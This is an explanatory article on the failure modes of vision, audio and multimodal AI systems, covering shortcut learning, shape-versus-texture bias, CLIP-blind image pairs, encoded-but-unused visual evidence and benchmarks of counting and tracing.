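# Failure Modes of Vision, Audio and Multimodal AI Systems

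## Failure modes and how the systems work

Vision, audio and multimodal AI systems are programs that take in or produce images, sound or video. Examples include programs that sort photographs, caption meetings, answer questions about an X-ray or draw a picture from a sentence. Each kind of input or output is a modality, and a multimodal system handles more than one. These systems learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and all of them make mistakes. Some mistakes are scattered and hard to predict, but others recur under certain conditions, such as a small object on a busy background or a long silence in a recording. A failure mode is a describable set of conditions under which a system fails much more often than usual.

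### From single errors to failure modes

Suppose a model that advises a self-driving car overlooks a cyclist in one photograph. An odd reflection may have caused the error, and it may never recur. If the model overlooks the cyclist in most pictures that combine a cyclist, a nearby barrier and rain, an engineer can name the conditions, reproduce the error and try to repair it. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, put the difference into a formula, which they wrote for a program that searches for such combinations. Let C be a set of conditions. The failure rate f(C) is the expected share of wrong answers over all inputs that meet C:

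f(C) = E[ 1(model's answer ≠ correct answer) ], averaged over inputs that meet C

The term 1(…) equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. C is a failure mode when f(C) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold the evaluator chooses.

Evaluators can't test a model on every possible picture of a cyclist in the rain, so they estimate the failure rate f(C) from a sample of m inputs. Chaudhary and colleagues used m = 5 and a threshold of τ = 60%, so three wrong answers out of five were enough to count a condition as a failure mode. With a sample this small, a condition with a true failure rate of 30% would still reach the threshold about one time in six. The team drew 20 images for each of its worst candidates as a check.

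One option is to flag a slice, a subset whose members share a describable feature, when its error rate exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to compare error rates. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses this approach for medical images and treats an attribute as important if the error rate is much higher among images that have it than among images of the same class that lack it. The two methods can disagree. If a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians overall and 5% of wheelchair users, its miss rate is fifty times higher for wheelchair users but still far below a 60% threshold. The comparison is usually more useful for rare and dangerous cases.

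An average score can easily hide poor performance on a subset of the data. For example, a classifier might look for people in 1,000 photographs of street crossings, 60 of which show rain at night. If it is wrong on 30 of those 60 and on 20 of the other 940, it makes 50 errors and is 95% accurate overall, but it does no better than a coin toss on rainy nights. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, named the medical version of this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases.

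A group of images on which a model underperforms should be describable, so that a person can tell whether a new image belongs to it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) gives the example "tennis rackets without people", which a person can check against any new photograph. A group made by simply collecting the model's errors has a failure rate of 100%, but it doesn't help predict whether the model will fail on the next image.

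Engineers outside machine learning use the term "failure mode" slightly differently. The standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 defines a failure as a system's inability to perform a required function within specified limits, and a failure mode as the form the failure takes. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts these definitions. Machine-learning researchers more often use "failure mode" to mean the conditions that cause the failure.

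### Images and sound as inputs

The formula depends on someone being able to tell a wrong answer from a right one. This is often harder with images and sound than with text, partly because recording them loses detail. Text reaches a computer as symbols from a fixed set. A language model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and software can rebuild the exact text from them. Light and air pressure vary continuously, but a camera measures light on a grid and a recorder measures pressure at fixed intervals. Detail finer than the spacing disappears or turns into a false pattern, such as the ripples on a striped shirt on television. Sound sampled 16,000 times a second, a common rate for speech, can't represent frequencies above 8,000 Hz, so part of the hiss in an "s" never reaches the system.

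A picture also has no single correct description. "A dog", "a wet spaniel" and "a beach at low tide" may all fit the same photograph. Speech consists of particular words, but people write the same words down in different ways. The usual score for speech recognition, word error rate, counts the substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the output into a reference transcript, and divides by the number of words in the reference. If the reference reads "I'm going to be late" and the system writes "I am going to be late", that is two errors in five words, or 40%, even though the transcript is accurate. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, standardise the text before scoring to avoid penalising such differences. A failure rate therefore depends on the rule for judging answers as well as on the system.

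### Image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, an image classifier whose first steps recur in many later systems. It cuts an image of H × W pixels into square patches P pixels wide, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The network adds a code for the patch's position in the image and puts one extra vector, the classification token, at the front. A stack of layers then mixes information among all the vectors. A small output layer, the classification head, converts the classification token into one score per class, and the network chooses the class with the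 highest score.

A vision network can lose information before its first layer, when software shrinks the photograph to the size the network accepts. It can lose more at the end, where a single vector has to represent the whole scene. The head can add false information because it scores only the classes on its list, so a classifier of dog breeds assigns a breed to a photograph of a cat. Training creates a subtler risk because it rewards any cue that predicts the label in the training pictures, including one that has nothing to do with the object.

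### Contrastive image-text models

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) does away with the fixed list. The OpenAI team behind *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) trained it on 400 million images paired with text. It has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. In each training step the encoders process a batch of N pairs, and the program computes the similarity s of every image with every text, an N × N table. Training raises the N entries for true pairs and lowers the rest. For image i it minimises

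−log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) )

where j runs over all N texts, and it does the same in the other direction, from text to image. To classify a picture afterwards, a user writes candidate descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and takes the one whose vector lies closest.

According to *Generative Models* (2026), the only training signal is which image belongs with which text. If a caption reads "a dog to the left of a red sofa" and the other captions in the batch are about weddings and lorries, the word "dog" is enough to find the match, so training does little to make the model preserve "left" or "red". Details that people leave out of captions get no direct training signal. The model also picks the closest description even when every candidate is wrong.

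### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. The common design has three parts, which *Vision Inference Former* (2026) sets out in equations. A vision encoder E turns the image I into a sequence of vectors, V = E(I). A connector f, often just a network of one or two layers, converts these into the language model's vector format, Z = f(V). The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, are placed in the input alongside the tokens of the user's question. The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the visual tokens, the question and the answer so far. Some designs drop the separate encoder, and *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) examines how such models scale.

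Much of the loss happens before the language model runs. Each visual token summarises a square of pixels, and the squares can be large. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token. The later Qwen3.8 encoder merges 16 × 16 pixel patches in the same way, so one token covers 32 × 32 pixels. According to *ResVision* (2026), this turns 3,072 colour values into 2,048 numbers. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, uses larger squares. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3's encoder divides an 896 × 896 image into 4,096 patches and averages them into 256 tokens. Each token covers 56 × 56 pixels, an area large enough to contain a line of small print.

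Many services also shrink large images before the model processes them. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, defines a visual token as 28 × 28 pixels. Each model has a limit on the longer edge and a limit on the number of tokens, and Anthropic scales an image down to the largest size that meets both. A screenshot of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels shrinks to 2,576 × 1,449 on the newer models and to 1,456 × 819 on the others, so letters 12 pixels tall shrink to 8 pixels on the newer models and to fewer than 5 on the others. OpenAI lets the user choose the level of detail. According to its *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6,000 × 6,000 image comes to 35,344 patches (188 to a side) at original detail, which is above the 30,000 that GPT-5.6 accepts, and to 2,500 patches (50 to a side) at the "high" setting.

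Invented details come mostly from the language model. Its next-token probabilities always add up to one, so it always produces another token, whether or not the visual tokens contain the answer. It has also learned from vast amounts of text which answers usually follow which questions, so it still writes a fluent sentence when the image doesn't determine the answer. Once the answer contains a wrong word, the model uses that word to compute the next ones.

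### Speech recognisers

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into written words. Whisper, which Radford and colleagues built at OpenAI, resamples a recording to 16,000 measurements a second and processes it in 30-second segments. Every 10 milliseconds, it computes the energy in each of 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window. *DiCoW* (2025) reports that later versions use 128 bands. These values form a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Each segment's spectrogram has 3,000 columns, which the first layers of the encoder reduce to 1,500. The decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, using the encoded sound and the tokens it has already written.

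The spectrogram discards everything above 8,000 Hz and blurs differences within a frequency band or time window. Overlapping voices end up in the same columns. The decoder can fill the gaps because it is an "audio-conditional language model", as Radford and colleagues call it. They sometimes also give it the preceding transcript, hoping that context will resolve unclear sounds. Context helps with a mumbled word in a predictable sentence, but relying on it can also lead such a decoder to produce plausible but incorrect words when the acoustic evidence is weak, a risk that *NLE* (2026) describes. Whisper has a special token for segments without speech, but the decoder has to predict that token instead of words.

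Speech recognisers differ in how much of a language model they contain. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) distinguishes three generations. Wav2Vec2 maps each slice of sound to letter probabilities and has no language model, so it can output strings that aren't words in any language. Whisper learned its language model while training on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. Newer recognisers feed the sound into a full pretrained language model. *Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing* (2026) describes their layout, which closely resembles that of a vision-language model. An encoder processes the sound, a projector lowers the time resolution and converts the encoder's output into a format the language model can use, and the language model writes the text.

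### Diffusion image generators

A diffusion generator works in the opposite direction, from text to image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, described the version behind Stable Diffusion. First they train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image to a small grid of numbers and rebuilds the image from the grid. If it compresses each side eightfold, a 512 × 512 picture becomes a 64 × 64 grid. Then they add random noise ε to the grids of training images and train a second network to predict the noise, by minimising the squared error

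‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here z_t is the grid after t steps of added noise, y is the prompt, τ is an encoder that turns the prompt into vectors, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, and passes the finished grid to the autoencoder, which turns it into pixels.

The prompt influences the image through cross-attention. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, each location in the image computes weights over the prompt's vectors and takes in a weighted mixture of them. The text encoder may blur which adjective belongs to which noun, or the attention weights may apply "red" to a table when the prompt describes red chairs. The autoencoder is lossy, so small lettering may be distorted. The squared-error loss has no term for the number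 of objects, such as chairs, in the image.

An image generator has to add details that the prompt doesn't specify. Given the prompt "a kitchen with three red chairs", it fills in the window, the floor and the light using patterns from its training images. A window is consistent with that prompt, but a fourth chair is an error because the prompt specifies three.

### Hallucination, grounding and language prior

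*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an output as hallucinated if it contains even one claim that the input does not support, and applies this definition to images, video and sound. A generated picture always contains more than its prompt, so for generators *OmniHallu* instead splits the prompt into claims and tests each one against the picture or recording.

A statement about an image can be true and still count as a hallucination if the image doesn't support it. Under the annotation rules in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the photograph shows a generic tropical beach, and by that definition it remains one even if the photograph was taken in Thailand. "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable when the Eiffel Tower is in the background. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026) distinguishes distorting evidence from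 fabricating it, using the example of a video model that reports a person standing up. The model has distorted a visible event if the person actually sits down, and has fabricated an event if the video shows neither movement.

The language prior is often suspected of causing fabrication. It consists of the probabilities a model assigns to answers from text alone, before any evidence from the image or sound. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, illustrate it with a photograph of a green banana. Asked for the colour, a model may answer "yellow", because bananas in text are usually yellow. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) would call "yellow" the prior-based answer and "green" the image-based one. The prior is not a defect in itself, since "yellow" is a sensible guess when a photograph of a banana is dark and blurred.

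Grounding is the dependence of an answer on what the image or sound contains, and accuracy alone does not measure it. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with the real images and 72 with blank ones. The images added only eight percentage points to its accuracy. Repeating a test without the image or sound is called a blind control, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which covers medical questions, calls the difference in accuracy the "blank drop". It also pairs questions with the wrong images and measures how much accuracy falls and how often the answer changes. A model may change most of its answers when an evaluator swaps the images, yet gain little accuracy from the correct ones, because its answers depend on the wrong part of the image.

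## Image classifiers that rely on the wrong cue

An image classifier can give correct answers by relying on the wrong cue. For example, a network trained to tell boats from buses can score well by detecting water if nearly every boat in its photographs is on water. Nobody notices the problem until the network is shown a boat on a trailer. Researchers call the water a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, and call the process shortcut learning.

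### Why training rewards shortcuts

Training adjusts a classifier to assign a higher probability to the correct label, but the objective has no term for how the network arrives at that label. Perception researchers writing in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, attribute classifiers' reliance on the wrong cue to this narrow focus on label accuracy.

A simple calculation helps show how a network can learn a shortcut instead of a better cue. Suppose the training set has 100 photographs of boats and buses. In 98 of them the background fits the vehicle, and in the other two it misleads (a boat on a trailer, a bus on a ferry). The usual loss for one photograph is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so each photograph pushes the network's scores towards the correct label with a strength of 1 − p. Before training, p is about 0.5 for every photograph. The vehicle's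 shape points to the right label all 100 times, so the total push towards using it is about 100 × 0.5 = 50. The background is right 98 times and wrong twice, so the push towards using it is about (98 − 2) × 0.5 = 48, almost as strong.

Suppose the network learns the background first and predicts from it with 98% confidence. The 98 ordinary photographs then push with a strength of 0.02 each and the two odd ones with 0.98 each. The total push towards learning the vehicle's shape is 3.92, about 8% of what it was. Without the two odd photographs, it would keep shrinking towards zero as the network grew more confident.

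How early a network learns a cue depends partly on how easy the cue is to compute. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* gives two reasons why networks learn surface texture more easily than outline. Far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary, and a network's first layers detect small local features such as lines and edges.

Ordinary testing doesn't expose the problem because developers usually set aside part of the same collection as test data. The background matches the vehicle there too, so a network that uses only the background scores 98%. Its accuracy equals the share of photographs in which the background matches the vehicle, which falls to zero in a dealer's yard where every boat sits on a trailer.

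### Chest drains in X-ray images

Relying on the wrong cue can harm patients when a classifier is used to detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. The tube is visible on later X-rays, so many archived images labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who have already had treatment. A network can lower its training loss by detecting the tube, which is often easier to see than the faint edge of a collapsed lung.

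In their work on hidden stratification, Luke Oakden-Rayner, Jared Dunnmon, Gustavo Carneiro and Christopher Ré tested a pneumothorax classifier on a large public collection of chest X-rays. They split the pneumothorax images by whether they showed a drain and scored the classifier on each group. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one.

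A single overall score can hide such a gap. If both groups are compared with the same disease-free images, the overall AUC is the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by group size. If four out of five pneumothorax images showed drains, it would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. But a hospital would want the classifier mainly for patients who have not yet been treated, and they are all in the lower-scoring group.

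The gap does not quite prove that the network detects the drain, because the two groups of patients may also differ in how much trapped air is visible. A more direct test would be to digitally remove the drain from an image and check whether the score falls. Someone with medical knowledge had to suspect drains, although algorithms can now search for such groups of patients.

### A cat with elephant skin

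Researchers can deliberately separate shape from texture in images of everyday objects. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this kind in 2019. Each of their cue-conflict images combines the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with elephant skin. A network that labels this image "cat" has relied on shape, and one that labels it "elephant" has relied on texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rely on shape about 95% of the time. Standard networks such as ResNet-50 rely on texture in 70–80% of trials.

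The usual summary of such a test is the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is calculated without the answers that match neither cue, and these can be a large share of the total. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, made 120,000 texture-swapped images from 3D computer models of objects. When only the outline conveyed the shape, five leading networks classified objects correctly by shape on 35% of trials and by texture on 27%. Their shape bias was therefore 35 / (35 + 27) = 56%, and their texture bias was 44%. Both figures leave out the remaining 38% of trials.

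People in the same study were right 87% of the time when asked for the shape and 56% of the time when asked for the texture. The same formula would give them a shape bias of 61%, compared with 56% for the networks. The comparison is rough because people had separate instructions for shape and texture, while the networks had none. Still, people recognised the shape two and a half times as often as the networks did, and the shape bias barely reflects that difference.

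### Same pieces, different animal

Doshi and colleagues argue that a network's shape bias can rise because it gets better at recognising shapes or simply because it gets worse at recognising textures. When they removed the conflicting texture from the background of the test images and left it on the object, shape-bias scores rose substantially across 86 networks, even though none had become better at recognising shapes.

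The Configural Shape Score measures whether a network can use the arrangement of an object's parts. An image generator produces 16 square patches that form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same patches, so a network can't tell them apart by texture alone. It earns a point only if it names both animals correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed once in 81 attempts, or 1.2% of the time.

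The test has 72 pairs. The table gives results for four of the networks, along with their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs with both animals right | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Labels, small image regions only | 61% | 4 of 72 | 6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 76% | 17 of 72 | 24% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84% | 44 of 72 | 61% |
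| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images matched with text | 75% | 56 of 72 | 78% |

The two Vision Transformers in the second and fourth rows have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, yet one recognises more than three times as many pairs as the other. DINOv2 models and models trained to match images with text, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, have the highest scores, which approach the human level. Three methods that reliably raise shape bias had little or no effect on the new score: training on pictures with altered textures, training on images subtly distorted to cause errors, and keeping only the most active units in each layer.

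Doshi and colleagues also studied how DINOv2 combines the parts of a picture. A Vision Transformer exchanges information among patches through attention. When they limited each patch to neighbours within one or two patches, the score fell sharply, with the greatest effect in the middle layers. When they blocked those neighbours and left only more distant patches, the score hardly changed. A high score therefore depends on comparing distant parts of the picture.

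Across the 86 networks, the new score also correlated at 0.76 with a measure of how much a network uses the object instead of the background (for example, the boat instead of the water). Shape bias correlated with that measure at only 0.32.

### Silhouettes and broken outlines

The anagram pictures still contain texture and internal detail. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University removed these in a study published in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks of varied design and training. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), some images were solid black silhouettes. Others showed a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable contour. Others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its internal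 details but destroyed the overall outline.

No network matched the human pattern of results across all these conditions, and every network did worse than people when the silhouette was the only clue. Some mistakes were bizarre, such as labeling cats as a "crossword puzzle" (Rhein-Zeitung, *Mensch besser als KI*, 2026).

This result is compatible with the high anagram scores. A network that relates a painted ear to a painted tail can use the parts themselves, whereas a silhouette has only a boundary. Most training photographs also contain texture, so the network has seen few images like a black cut-out, while a person who grew up with cartoons and road signs has seen many.

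In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) at EPFL in Switzerland tested contour integration, the joining of fragments of an outline into a whole, in 50 people and 1,038 networks. They replaced each object's outline with either short line segments that follow the contour or dots that have no direction, and kept between 12% and 100% of these fragments. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

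People were right about half the time with only 35% of the fragments. Their accuracy, estimated from fitted curves, rose from roughly 21% with the fewest fragments to 83% with all of them. Networks that had to answer directly stayed close to chance. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal features, using 120 fragmented practice images per level. With this help, the networks averaged about 25% accuracy with the fewest fragments and 44% with all of them. They did about as well as people when there were very few fragments, but gained much less from each additional piece of outline.

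However, the largest of the networks, trained on about five billion images, began to approach human accuracy. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the team tested separately, performed almost indistinguishably from people, though it was given no practice images. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, a later conference abstract from the same group (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), covers the same numbers of people and networks but reports that every network was far below human level on the fragmented images. The 2025 paper reports the results in much more detail, and its evidence that some models did well is hard to dismiss.

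### Is the gap structural?

Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the *iScience* paper describes the gap as structural rather than a problem of data or scale. But according to the same article, the paper's leading hypothesis is that the gap comes from training on large passive datasets. The article's list of possible remedies includes synthetic training images and a loss function that penalises errors on shape-only pictures. If these could work, the gap is at least partly due to training.

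Some networks are limited by their architecture. BagNet-33 bases its features on regions no more than 33 pixels wide, so it cannot relate a head to a distant tail, and its anagram score is near chance. A Vision Transformer has no such restriction. The two ViT-B/16 models in the table share a basic design and differ mainly in training, yet one scores 24% and the other 78%, so the design does not prevent the higher score. The comparison can't establish whether the text or the much larger training set caused the improvement.

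The EPFL results suggest the same thing. Across the 1,038 networks, the number of training images had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on fragmented objects, which corresponds to about two-thirds of the variation. The correlation for computing power per image was 0.33, and the type of architecture mattered less than either. These are only correlations, and large datasets may differ from small ones in content as well as size, so Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained several copies of a small network, ResNet-18, on ordinary photographs together with fragmented versions. The copies got better at recognising fragmented objects and developed a stronger shape bias than a network trained on altered textures specifically to increase that bias. They also became slightly worse at recognising ordinary colour photographs.

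Doshi (2025) found that standard convolutional networks don't link aligned edges into contours after ordinary training on object recognition, but can learn to with further training. In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) trained two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, on degraded pictures. They then compared the level of blur or noise at which the networks and people could first recognise an object. All the networks trained this way matched human thresholds better than networks trained on clean pictures. Training on blur helped with both blur and noise, while training on mild noise or simulated snow, fog or rain helped much less. The distortion apparently has to be severe enough to destroy the fine detail the network would otherwise rely on.

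Faces show this particularly clearly because texture can be removed from them altogether. Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception*, trained networks on faces that had geometry but no texture, and these networks also readily handled textured faces. Networks trained on face photographs had almost no success with a task based on geometry alone. In photographs both cues identify the person, so training does little to make a network learn the geometry, just as it did little to make the boat classifier learn the hull.

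There is still a case for a deeper difference between networks and people. The *iScience* networks were already trained in widely varying ways, and none matched people on silhouettes, so existing methods are not enough for that task. Networks also need far more examples. In an experiment reported by Temple University (2025), children aged three to five identified briefly flashed objects, and the only models that did better were trained on more visual data than a person could ever take in. Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that the kind of visual experience may matter as well as the amount, since photographers prefer clear views, while people constantly see objects that are half hidden.

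A network with a higher score may still not perceive shape as people do. Cutler and colleagues added shading and shadows to their texture-swapped images, which narrowed the gap between networks and people. But the additions helped people mainly when an object was seen from an unusual angle, where shading helps reveal its three-dimensional form, while they helped networks most on familiar views. Cutler and colleagues conclude that the networks treat shading as another surface pattern, much like texture.

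## What vision-language models miss in a picture

Vision-language models get some questions about visual details wrong, such as which way a dog is facing or how many eggs a tray holds, even when almost anyone could answer by looking. One explanation is that the image encoder turns visibly different pictures into nearly the same numbers, so the language model can't tell them apart. Another is that the numbers contain the detail, but finding it takes repeated looks at different parts of the picture, which the model does badly. A better encoder would help with the first problem but do little for the second.

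### Pictures that CLIP confuses

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, found a way to search for pictures that an encoder confuses. They passed photographs from two large collections through CLIP, the encoder in most open vision-language models at the time, and through DINOv2, which learns from images alone. For each network they measured the similarity of two photographs as the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

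similarity(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A pair counted as CLIP-blind if its similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. The second condition excluded pairs of photographs that look alike. Many of the remaining pairs differed in orientation, viewpoint or number of objects, details that captions often leave out.

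MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) is a test of 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" A model earns a point only if it answers correctly for both pictures in a pair, so guessing between two options would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25% on pairs. A model could score below chance if it can't tell the two pictures apart, because it would then give the same answer to both and get one wrong.

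Making CLIP larger helped only a little. In a related test, CLIP models had to match pairs of images to short descriptions. The original model got 19.3% of pairs right, and one with about twelve times as many parameters got 33.3%. Two vision-language models built on CLIP tended to do badly on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. But these correlations rest on only nine categories and don't prove that CLIP caused the other models' errors.

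A comparison by Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, suggests that the encoder was only part of the problem. They turned the MMVP questions into captions and tested CLIP against LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses the same CLIP encoder with its weights unchanged. CLIP got 14.0% of pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0%. On a separate test of telling left from right, CLIP scored 1.9% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.2%.

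The difference comes largely from what each system takes from the encoder. CLIP compares a caption with one summary vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 vectors, one for each patch. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary vector, its score on left and right fell from 68.9% to 8.7%. The patch vectors still contained much of the detail missing from the summary vector. The two pictures in a CLIP-blind pair have similar summary vectors, but a vision-language model may still be able to use the patch vectors to tell them apart.

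Some researchers have tried to repair the vision encoder. When Tong and colleagues blended DINOv2's features into LLaVA, its answers about visual detail improved, but it got worse at following instructions as DINOv2's share grew. Interleaving visual tokens from CLIP and DINOv2 avoided that trade-off. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune CLIP itself that raised its average score on the image-description pairs. By July 2026, according to *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), MMVP and similar tests were largely saturated, with leading models scoring too high for the tests to separate them.

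### Details lost after the encoder

To test whether a detail survives encoding, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the detail from a model's internal numbers. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) uses one for questions about an object's colour, material or shape. Suppose a model is asked the colour of a red traffic light. At each layer of the language model, the probe converts the visual tokens that cover the light into a ranking of words and checks whether "red" ranks above the other colours. These tokens come before the question in the input, so its wording can't affect them. If the probe finds both the light and the correct colour but the model answers "green", the evidence was encoded but unused.

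By this measure, unused evidence accounted for 84.4% of the errors of LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A probe can be right by luck, so the team calculated a lower bound for each share. They added noise to the object and ran the probe again. Let r be the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing in the original picture, and q the share in which it finds nothing in the noisy one. Missing evidence explains at most r/q of the errors, provided the probe finds nothing at least as often when evidence is truly missing as when noise is added. For LLaVA, r was 15.6% and r/q was 22.5%, so at least 77.5% of the errors involved unused evidence. The lower bound for Qwen was 61.0%.

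The team then strengthened the model's attention to the object's region, which corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, although most of the errors remained. Both models are also small and several generations old, and the questions concern a single property of a single object.

Counting shows a similar gap in a newer model. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests people and models on counting each colour in a computer-generated 3D object. People got 93.3% right and the best of 16 models got 7.2%. Qwen3.5-27B got 3.0%, yet a probe recovered the exact counts 65.0% of the time from the numbers fed into its language model. Training can repair much of this gap, as fine-tuning on the task raised one model from 3.0% to 68.6%, but that model's answers about which colours were most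 common still didn't always match its counts.

Results from charts are similar. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined three models. A probe recovered the positions of data points from the vision encoder with 100% accuracy, but was less accurate in the language model's layers. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined pictures where altering the image barely affected the answer. Probes on the encoders of six models usually detected the change. This is weaker evidence, because detecting a change is easier than identifying the detail a question depends on.

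Encoders still lose some information. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) reports that probes read spatial cues almost perfectly from every model tested, but read colour and the distinction between foreground and background only weakly at any depth. The colour result seems to conflict with the success of Veikherman and colleagues' probe, although that probe was given the object's location. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for spatial cues, tracing older models' poor spatial understanding to the encoder and their poor counting to the language model. How much of the failure comes from the encoder depends on the model, the visual detail and the probing method, so the 84.4% figure shouldn't be applied to vision-language models in general.

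### Tasks that need repeated looking

To count the loops in a tangle of rope, a person follows one strand by eye and goes back to check the crossings. Zhang and colleagues built the ActiveVision test to measure whether models can do something similar. They argue that earlier tests, such as BlindTest with its very simple questions about shapes, show that models do worse than people but don't isolate which ability the models lack.

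ActiveVision has 85 pictures, five for each of 17 tasks. For each picture, a program draws random positions, shapes or curves, which gives an exact answer, and an image generator then redraws the result as a realistic scene, for example by turning loops into ropes on driftwood. The randomness keeps a short description from containing the answer. Twenty scattered dots have 190 pairwise spatial relations, far more than a sentence can describe, so a model that describes the picture once and reasons from the description loses information it needs. In principle, a model could avoid this by attending to different visual tokens as it writes each word of its reasoning.

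The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, answered correctly for 9 of the 85 pictures (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 answered three correctly. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about 34 seconds per picture. GPT-5.5 without the image scored 2.4%. With only 85 pictures, a 95% confidence interval for the best score runs from about 6% to 19%. The ranking of the models is therefore unreliable, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be chance.

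Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest reasoning setting increased accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while the cost per picture rose almost a hundredfold.

Zhang and colleagues designed the tasks around three characteristic errors, then examined 18 runs to see how the models failed. In counting tasks they expected partial coverage, in which a model finds five or six of ten items and stops, or merges neighbouring items into one. The models undercounted, as expected, and by more as the true number rose.

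In tracing tasks, such as following a rope through its crossings, the researchers expected models to jump from the start to a guessed endpoint, an error they call gestalt interpolation. In three tasks where the model had to list every step, most answers went wrong within the first step or two, and no model completed a single route. Failure this early rules out small errors adding up as the main cause of the low scores. The scores alone could not rule this out, because a model that got each step right 80% of the time would complete a ten-step route only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

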